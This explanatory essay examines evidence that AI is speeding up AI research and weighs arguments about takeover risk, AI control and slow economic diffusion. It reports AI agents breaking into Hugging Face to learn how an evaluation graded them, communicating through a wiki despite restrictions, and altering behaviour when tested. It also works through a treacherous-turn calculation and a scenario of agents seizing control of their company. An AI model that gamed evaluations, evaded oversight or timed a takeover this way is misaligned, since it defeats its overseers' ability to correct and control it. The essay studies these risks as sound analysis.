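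Outsiders would need METR's unpublished evidence to judge how much AI contributed and how long the acceleration might last. Without it, readers have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as the team puts it. Publishing all of it might not end the argument. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the team did not fully agree among themselves.

METR has reasons to be careful with Anthropic, because it relies on AI companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. It took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

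Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold, according to Brinsa. METR's outside access to a private version revealed a central estimate just below twofold, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From the figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and it judged that the public report understated what was happening.

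The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing filing that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

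METR's comparison does not quite settle that question, because the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate as its baseline, while METR uses the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the multiple.

### From a doubling of progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation assumes that AI caused essentially all of the doubling, and that the benchmark index tracks effective compute, the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. She then reasons in three steps:

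1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If they supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
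2. **From algorithms to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If AI adds only labour, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in pace, which gives a range of 4 to 9.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing merely to hold the doubled pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the gain may need to be about tenfold.

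She uses "tenfold gain" to mean that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. This is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people cannot do ten times as much valuable work as one. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same acceleration.

The calculation is sensitive to its starting point. This table applies the first two steps to the range of speed-ups that would not surprise METR, supposing in each case that AI caused all of it:

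| Speed-up in overall progress | Gain in labour if algorithms supplied half of earlier growth | Gain if they supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

Squaring turns a modest uncertainty about progress into a much larger one about labour. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff reported on Slack. But her calculation allows anything from 2 to 25, and many possible poll results would fall in that range, so the match adds little evidence.

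The estimate also depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery by only about 23%. If that is right, making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would require roughly 20 to 40 times as many researchers. Hiring or extra compute for experiments would lower the estimate, since either could have produced some of the speedup attributed to AI.

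### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra's larger claim is that if better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner, then naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's figures are compatible with this, but they only compare the average speed before October 2025 with the average speed after.

Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in one calendar year as it used to make in two. If the pace stays there, it will make six years of progress, at the old pace, in three years. If the pace doubles again each year, it will make 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. The two paths are identical in the first year, which is the only one with data so far. Researchers would have to measure whether the pace keeps rising over several more generations of models to tell them apart.

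The third step of Cotra's calculation is also a reason for caution. If AI's help stopped growing once it reached tenfold, progress would gradually slow down again instead of staying at twice the old pace.

METR saw no bottlenecks that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. This is some evidence for compounding, and METR had seen data that outsiders have not. However, METR was not confident in this conclusion, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the absence of obvious bottlenecks significant despite these limits.

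### Other measurements of research ability

Two weeks later, METR released a broader test of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update extends METR's "time horizon" measure, which is the length of the longest tasks a model can manage, based on how long people need to complete them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months, and that the new results continue the exponential trend for some abilities.

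Models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training on checkable answers helps less on such tasks, because nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was worth starting.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds no acceleration on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without outside tools, but there was too little early data on that metric to detect a change reliably. Programming benchmarks can also overstate the quality of AI's work. A March entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the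 AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

### How forecasters read the same evidence

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because AI is already speeding up research more than he expected and is improving faster too. He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

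To explain the difference, he divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the assessment adds to each:

| Stage of the loop | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour increases total research effort, even if compute does not grow faster | Slightly stronger, though compute may still limit it later |
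| More research effort produces more capable AI | A bit stronger |

The first stage looks stronger because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour. The second stage is harder to judge. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing on its own, but it is little evidence for or against milder versions of the bottleneck, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace. Even a sixfold limit, the low estimate that Davidson had earlier calculated and rejected, is consistent with everything METR observed. The assessment also leaves open how much progress depends on algorithms that help only at larger scale.

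The part of the acceleration that AI did not cause supports the third stage. If progress sped up in late 2025 with little extra effort, each unit of effort must have achieved more than people thought. Sceptics who credit AI with less of the speed-up should therefore find this stage more plausible, unless hiring or compute for experiments explains the rest. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

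The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had shifted its timeline to 2027 by mid-November, and Davidson describes himself as less bullish than the group seems to be. In the group's 2025 scenario, a leading company's AI speeds up algorithmic progress threefold in January 2027 and about fiftyfold by that September, leading to superintelligence around the end of the year. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's algorithms were improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast in October 2026, progress was about three months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz likewise puts it several months ahead.

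The scenario's writers had since come to expect later dates, and the new evidence moved them back towards their original story. That evidence supports the early part of the story much better than the rest. Going from a threefold to a fiftyfold speedup in eight months requires strong compounding, which nobody has yet observed.

How surprising people found the assessment depended on what they had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly because he had already expected something similar, and he points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data, that Claude might lead the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

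In an exchange about how soon AI will surpass any human expert, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. They disagree less than the usual contrast between believers and sceptics suggests. Even a 20% chance of such a change within about two years would be reason enough for a government to prepare.

Erdil's estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's is better than even. To move someone from 20% to 50%, new evidence would have to be four times as likely if AI were on course to surpass every expert by then than if it were not. Another year of progress at twice the old pace would hardly be strong enough evidence, since both men could have expected it. A clear rise to four times the old pace, especially on work that computers cannot check, would be much more informative.

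Neither forecast gives the chance of a takeover. An AI can surpass human experts and still do what people ask, and people can't infer from its speed of progress whether it will. METR also treated speed and danger separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, even though it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

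## Whether a far more capable AI could seize power suddenly

An AI that surpassed every human expert would not automatically control anything. The argument that it might take control suddenly needs four premises, and critics of the argument reject different ones:

1. AI capability rises quickly to far beyond human level.
2. Some of the resulting systems pursue aims that their overseers did not intend.
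3. Those systems could defeat human institutions, along with any other AI systems that defended them.
4. Nobody detects and stops them in time.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think superintelligence would very likely be goal-oriented and very likely have the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's methods.

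The measurements of faster AI research bear only on the first premise. If that premise is true and each of the other three has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of a takeover is 12.5%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 73%. Moderate disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion.

### Smooth progress and a sudden takeover

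A takeover might be sudden even if capability grew without a jump, because one actor could gain what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. The same head start gives a larger advantage when the technology is improving faster. If a company's AI doubles its research capacity every three months, a rival six months behind has a quarter of that capacity. If the doubling takes one month, the same delay leaves the rival with a sixty-fourth. During a fast takeoff, a lead that would be unremarkable in most industries could therefore become overwhelming, even if every competitor's capability grew along the same smooth curve.

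But a big lead does not guarantee conquest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought an AI might have fewer scruples and internal divisions than a human government. But American leaders also had few bombs and no easy way to occupy a continent, and an AI would face similar practical obstacles.

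Bostrom's other idea is the treacherous turn. An AI whose aims conflict with those of its overseers has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they could retrain it or switch it off. That reason disappears once the AI is strong enough to overpower them. Until then, people would see good behaviour whether or not they could trust the AI.

A short calculation shows why the change could be abrupt. Let p be the AI's chance of success if it tries to seize power now. S is the value it places on success, F the value it places on failure, and C the value of continuing to cooperate, including the option of trying later. Trying is the better choice when

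pS + (1 − p)F > C, which is the same as p > (C − F)/(S − F).

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60, it will wait until its chance of success passes 60%. If its strength grows steadily, so that this chance rises from zero by five percentage points a month, people will see a year of cooperation and then a sudden attempt that will probably succeed.

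The same formula shows when failed attempts would give people a warning. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month gains little by waiting. If C is only 10, it tries once its chance of success passes 10%, and about nine in ten such attempts fail. An AI that overestimates its chances would also act too early. A company that trains many systems should therefore expect some clumsy attempts before a competent one, unless the systems are patient or become competent very quickly.

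A takeover can also look sudden even if people lost control gradually. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge. He expects people to lose the ability to change course more gradually than the phrase "point of no return" suggests. The public might date a takeover to a particular week even though the last chance to prevent it had passed months before.

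### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, now thinks an AI takeover could happen within a year. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto and an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), in which he spoke as a private citizen. Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), both news reports, give further figures.

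| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | Assumption | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year, able to overthrow the government | About 1 in 3 | Developers do not slow down | Patel |
| AI takeover within a year | About 10% | None stated | Patel |
| AI takeover within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them | Patel |
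| Misaligned AI stops people living normally within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Maybe 20% | None stated | Wilkins |
| AI takeover, no period stated | A coin flip | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Wilkins |
| AI takeover within three years | Near 50% | AI labs take no proactive steps | EconoTimes |

These figures are compatible because they describe different outcomes under different conditions. For example, the 20% is higher than the 10% because it also covers serious harm short of a takeover. All the figures are rough. Christiano described the 10% as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which is a claim about the order of magnitude.

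The two main estimates are a 10% chance of takeover within a year and at most a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year. If such a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence, once built, would take over before the year was out. That is a high probability for the second, third and fourth premises combined, and it rests on Christiano's judgement.

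Christiano has changed his estimate of when an AI takeover could happen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's assessment of Anthropic. In September, before that assessment came out, Christiano (2026) had already written in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that losing control in the very near term was a meaningful risk, and that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

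Christiano's account of how it would happen has changed much less. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the world Christiano describes is, apart from its timing, remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. He still expects automated research to speed up further research, rather than a single discovery to change everything. In 2021 he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He now gives a 10% chance to a takeover within the year. That would be fast by his own definition, since world output could hardly double over a four-year period before it, but the 10% fits within his earlier estimate.

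The reassuring part of Christiano's old view relied on a period in which AI was already transforming the economy but was still too weak to take over. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano now describes a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months. This forecast is harder to reconcile with that part of his old view, and it would leave companies and governments very little time to learn from weaker systems.

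In his takeover scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a large group of an AI company's own agents gains effective control of the company and escapes. Billions of superhuman copies then take control of internet-dependent infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Gibbs adds that Christiano thinks such a system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary citizens might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or officials and technology companies were abusing AI.

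Other people who take the danger seriously think a one-year forecast is too fast. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that this progress does not show that automated research would quickly produce AI better than top experts at everything else.

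### Whether AI systems would have unintended aims

Developers cannot write the aims they want directly into a model. In reinforcement learning, they have the model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores highly. Christiano warned in a September statement, quoted in the Chinese news report *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网, 2026), that this teaches models to get as much reward as possible. But a score only approximates what developers want. Even without malice or human-like ambition, a model that cared about the score, or about something that usually goes with it, could sometimes do better by interfering with the scoring, gathering resources and hiding the evidence than by doing the task honestly.

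Several incidents in 2026 give the second premise some support. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of control during tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The case is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes break into real systems to score well, but it does not show that they want lasting power or could defeat a government.

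Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures other important issues. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) keeps the word but separates four activities. AI systems have already done two of them, breaking into other systems and breaking out of their own containment. The other two, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from the inside, remain hypothetical.

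The main evidence against the second premise is that today's AI systems mostly treat people well. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much weight to give this evidence. Its weight depends on how well an untrustworthy AI could hide that it is untrustworthy. Suppose a trustworthy AI behaves well in 99% of tests, and an untrustworthy but clumsy one in only 50%. If the tests are independent, ten good results in a row multiply the odds that the AI is trustworthy by about 900. If the untrustworthy AI hides skilfully and behaves well in 98% of tests, the same ten results multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

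Good behaviour is therefore better evidence about weak systems than about strong ones. Christiano said in his lectures that models can already detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. That makes test results less informative, although it does not show that a model has a hidden plan.

Nobody can guarantee what aims a superintelligent system will have. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed in June 2026 that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so success with today's models may not carry over. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working, and hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence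 explosion. This would mean relying, at least for a while, on systems that may not be trustworthy.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the third premise. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change the world around it. A brilliant adviser locked in a room, for example, is very capable but has little power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced, and that a growing share of human work will be controlling it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it hard to think clearly about a world with advanced AI.

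*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power in real life depends more on the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together than on clever strategy, which games such as Go and Diplomacy reward in isolation. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, however well or badly the president reasons. Humans also had roughly modern brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities or engines, so raw intelligence did not quickly give them command of the planet.

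These points count heavily against the idea that a single clever program would outwit everyone, but less against the idea that a large population of AI systems would. The same post notes that IQ predicts the success of nations much better than that of individuals, because intelligent people benefit one another. Millions of AI copies working together would resemble a nation more than an individual. They would also start with much of the knowledge that human societies took millennia to accumulate, because it is in their training data.

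People could also hand authority to AI systems. A company that lets AI agents approve payments and manage its servers may outcompete one that checks every action. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can choose how much to delegate. That is true, but companies under commercial pressure make that choice. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

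They also admitted paying too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI. This affects a central part of their case. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis as a long causal chain between capability and impact, in which risks and benefits arise when people deploy AI. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so the usual delays in adoption did not prevent it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues more broadly that AI's effects might be gradual only at first.

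Narayanan and Kapoor also reject fast takeoff and call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They therefore partly deny the first premise. Someone who accepts that premise can still agree that power differs from capability, but needs another reason to think that vastly superior systems would fail to turn capability into power.

### Armies, factories and human cooperation

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, identifies three ways an AI might overcome a military. It could take control of existing weapons, build its own, or persuade and threaten leaders until the armed forces stood down. He thinks each would be far harder than takeover stories suggest.

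The US military has more than two million people and roughly 750 bases in about 80 foreign countries and territories. Most of its equipment is physically guarded, needs people to operate it and has no connection to the internet. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. The military is also slow to replace old technology, and used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019, so replacing such equipment with weapons that AI could command would take a long time.

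To build its own arsenal, an AI would need mines, factories and transport, and at first it would need people to run most of them. It would also depend on human technicians to keep its data centres supplied with power and spare parts, so it would not survive if it destroyed the economy too early.

This objection is strongest against a military conquest within a year. Over a decade, armies might buy autonomous weapons and factories might use many more robots, which would shrink the obstacles Steckler describes. He replies that the delay would also give people time to become more alert to the danger. Ajeya Cotra, whom he quotes, expects nearly the opposite. She thinks that as AI agents take over more work, they could come to control the AI company itself, and that governments and armed forces might by then depend on them completely.

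A takeover might also happen without a battle. Plotters have carried out many coups with a small part of the army, because the rest waited to see who was winning or obeyed whoever seemed to be in charge. Christiano's scenario relies on this kind of confusion and on human allies, so it is mostly a version of Steckler's third route, for which counting military equipment such as helicopters is less informative. Technical analysis cannot tell us whether soldiers, officials and engineers would keep cooperating with a government whose communications they could no longer trust.

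Steckler thinks no single obstacle is insurmountable, but that together they make the worst outcomes improbable. That reasoning is sound for any one route, but an AI with several routes needs only one to work. The obstacles are also not independent, because an AI capable enough to overcome one would probably be good at overcoming others, and a government that had learned to block one route would probably watch the rest.

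### Rival AI systems

An AI that tried to seize power would probably face other AIs of similar strength, because several companies build leading models. People would also still control most of the world's computers, money and weapons. If loyal AI systems outnumbered hostile ones, they could find security flaws first, trace intrusions and help governments respond. In that case, a small lead would not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

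This gives less protection if the rivals are not independent of each other. Copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share the same flaws, so a million copies may offer little more safety than one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, Kokotajlo imagines a future in which the values of just one to ten minds direct the economy and its robots. Kapoor and Narayanan report an example of copies acting together in the 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI agents used an old wiki website to communicate despite restrictions on doing so.

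Models from different companies would be more independent, but they might still have more to gain by bargaining with one another than by defending people. They could also fight, with people caught in between. A contributor to a collection from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre warns that some governments and companies might keep control of their own AIs yet fail to protect their people from uncontrolled AIs that cause war and pollution.

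Christiano fears that weak security could let a foreign government steal a leading company's models or methods. Theft would reduce the leader's advantage, making it harder for one system to overpower all the others. But it would also make it harder for the leader to slow down for safety, since the thief could carry on. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take at least several months. Rival AIs of equal strength are useful in a crisis only if people can trust them, and a race gives each developer less time to check whether they can.

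### Whether anyone would notice and stop it

Ordinary security measures, an approach researchers call AI control, could stop an AI whatever its aims. Developers can isolate test systems from the internet, give agents only the permissions they need, log agents' actions, and require a person to approve dangerous ones. Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods such as these would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They think extra spending on control would achieve more than extra spending on giving models the right aims, and they want the law to hold AI companies liable for what their agents do.

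The incidents also support what the two call their continuity hypothesis. People noticed and widely publicised the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, as one would expect if dangerous behaviour appeared in weak systems first. This counts against the version of the treacherous turn in which the first bad behaviour anyone sees is the takeover itself.

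It's weaker evidence that future warnings will come in time. People can only count the misbehaviour they discover, so the known cases will always include the clumsiest agents. A warning also has to lead to action before the next generation of models arrives. If that generation is two years away, a company can investigate, redesign its systems and test the changes. If it is two months away, the company may not finish its report on the problem in time. The first premise affects the fourth here, because faster growth in capability leaves people fewer failures to learn from.

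Control also becomes harder once AI does the security work. An agent that maintains a company's software may have access to the tools that monitor the agent itself. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with capability only if companies and governments invest enough. They are cautiously optimistic that this will happen. Christiano, who is much less optimistic, said in Toronto that "our brakes" may already not be good enough, and that developers should slow down now while they improve their ability to slow down later.

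Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when to intervene. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, points out that the companies building advanced AI retain considerable power to define its risks and set the terms of their own scrutiny. Even a company that recognised a danger might continue because it expected a competitor to do so. Christiano considers it especially dangerous if the United States decides that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. All sides could then recognise the danger and still continue development.

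### People who use AI to seize power

A sudden seizure of power does not require a disobedient AI. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, lists a group of humans using AI against everyone else as one way in which AI might disempower humanity. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could do this within one country, and identify three dangers:

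- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or company could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that later work throughout a government or army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could gain sole use of AI that is unusually good at the things a coup requires, such as planning, persuasion and weapons design.

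*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a summary on the forum LessWrong, compares the argument that AI could enable a coup with the argument for an AI takeover. Both start with superhuman AI. In the takeover argument, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in the coup argument it seizes power for a small group that controls it. The coup argument therefore needs a premise about human ambition, for which history offers plenty of evidence, instead of one about machine psychology.

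Several objections to the AI takeover scenario are also weaker here. A president already has legal authority, soldiers and buildings, so the gap between capability and power is much smaller. Steckler's point about human cooperation still applies, since would-be dictators have always needed officers and officials who might refuse, but AI could remove that check by doing their jobs. A plot may also be harder to detect, because an order from a lawful leader looks legitimate until its purpose becomes clear. Better control of AI would not solve the problem, since the plotters need an AI that does exactly what its owner wants.

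*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous analysis (nonplus, 2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that probability involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company's leaders alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because their own government could see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

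The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and reliably following its controllers' intentions, so it shouldn't be added to Christiano's 10%, which is mostly about AI that doesn't follow them. It comes from the author's gut estimates and a simple model that relies on more such estimates. It concerns who might end up in control, not how quickly. An autocracy could overtake its rivals over many years, and an elected leader with obedient AI systems could weaken courts, elections and the press one at a time without sending troops into the streets.

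## Why new technology usually changes the economy slowly, and whether AI would

How quickly companies, armies and governments come to depend on AI affects how easily anyone could use it to seize power, and largely determines its effect on jobs and incomes. Earlier technologies of similar reach took decades to change the economy. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. People who expect gradual change think AI will face similar delays, however capable it becomes.

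### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known version of this argument. They adapt an older theory of how innovations spread, which separates invention (new methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products into everyday use). They also divide diffusion in two, because individuals can pick up a tool long before organisations and laws change to suit it. In slides about the essay he and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and lists what slows it down:

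| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | Making a capable system reliable enough for real work |
| Diffusion: early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
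| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation of products | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

A system that does well on benchmarks can be hard to turn into a useful product. If an AI gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). That failure rate can be acceptable in programming if automatic tests catch the mistakes, but it often isn't in a hospital. Benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. An AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

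Some knowledge comes only from practice. Narayanan uses self-driving cars, which took decades to develop, to illustrate how adoption and innovation depend on each other. Developers need experience on real roads to improve the cars, but they can put cars there only as fast as safety allows. He expects AI in general to depend more on this kind of learning, now that models have learned from the internet.

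Organisations and laws change more slowly still, and less predictably. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. The guide also argues that earlier technology has already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so those tasks rarely hold a business back. In law and scientific research, competition can cancel out the gains. For example, if the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, the court won't decide the case any sooner.

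Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their theory. The relevant evidence is how people use AI and what organisations change as a result.

### How electricity changed factories

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows alongside them. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how manufacturers replaced this system in three steps:

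1. **One motor for the whole factory.** From about 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms.
2. **One motor for each group of machines.** In the 1890s, manufacturers began to give each workshop its own motor and a short shaft, so that it could run or stop independently.
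3. **One motor for each machine.** A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but the older arrangement remained common into the 1920s. With no shafts overhead, machines could stand in the order in which the work moved through the factory.

The table shows the spread of electric motors alongside growth in output per hour of work, calculated from Devine's figures for American manufacturing.

| Decade | Electric share of power for machinery at its end | Growth in output per hour, per year |
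|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1909–1919 | Just over 50% | 1.1% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

By 1919, electricity supplied half the power used in factories, but productivity growth had still not risen. The costs explain much of the delay. Fuel was usually between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, and motors driving groups of machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Switching therefore saved an owner less than 1% of total costs, too little to justify scrapping a working steam plant. The large gains came from rearranging the work. In 1901, an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Some manufacturers therefore knew about the main benefit almost twenty years before productivity surged.

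To get that benefit, most firms had to replace their buildings as well as their engines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the slow adoption to still-usable factories designed around steam or water power. Electricity also became much cheaper after 1914, once political changes let utilities build large regional networks. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms put up single-storey factories with lighter walls and a motor on every machine. For about three decades, manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and the improvement reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

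David and Wright attribute the surge to expensive labour as well as technology. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Higher wages gave employers a reason to keep experienced workers and use them well. Without that pressure, electricity might have taken even longer to raise productivity.

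This history supports the gradual view on both the timing and the size of the change. Even in the 1920s, productivity across the private economy rose by only about 22%, or 2% a year, because farms and other businesses improved far less than factories. But the history also shows that a technology can spread slowly and then have large effects quite suddenly. Factory work changed more in the ten years after 1919 than in the previous thirty.

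### One slow step can hold back the rest

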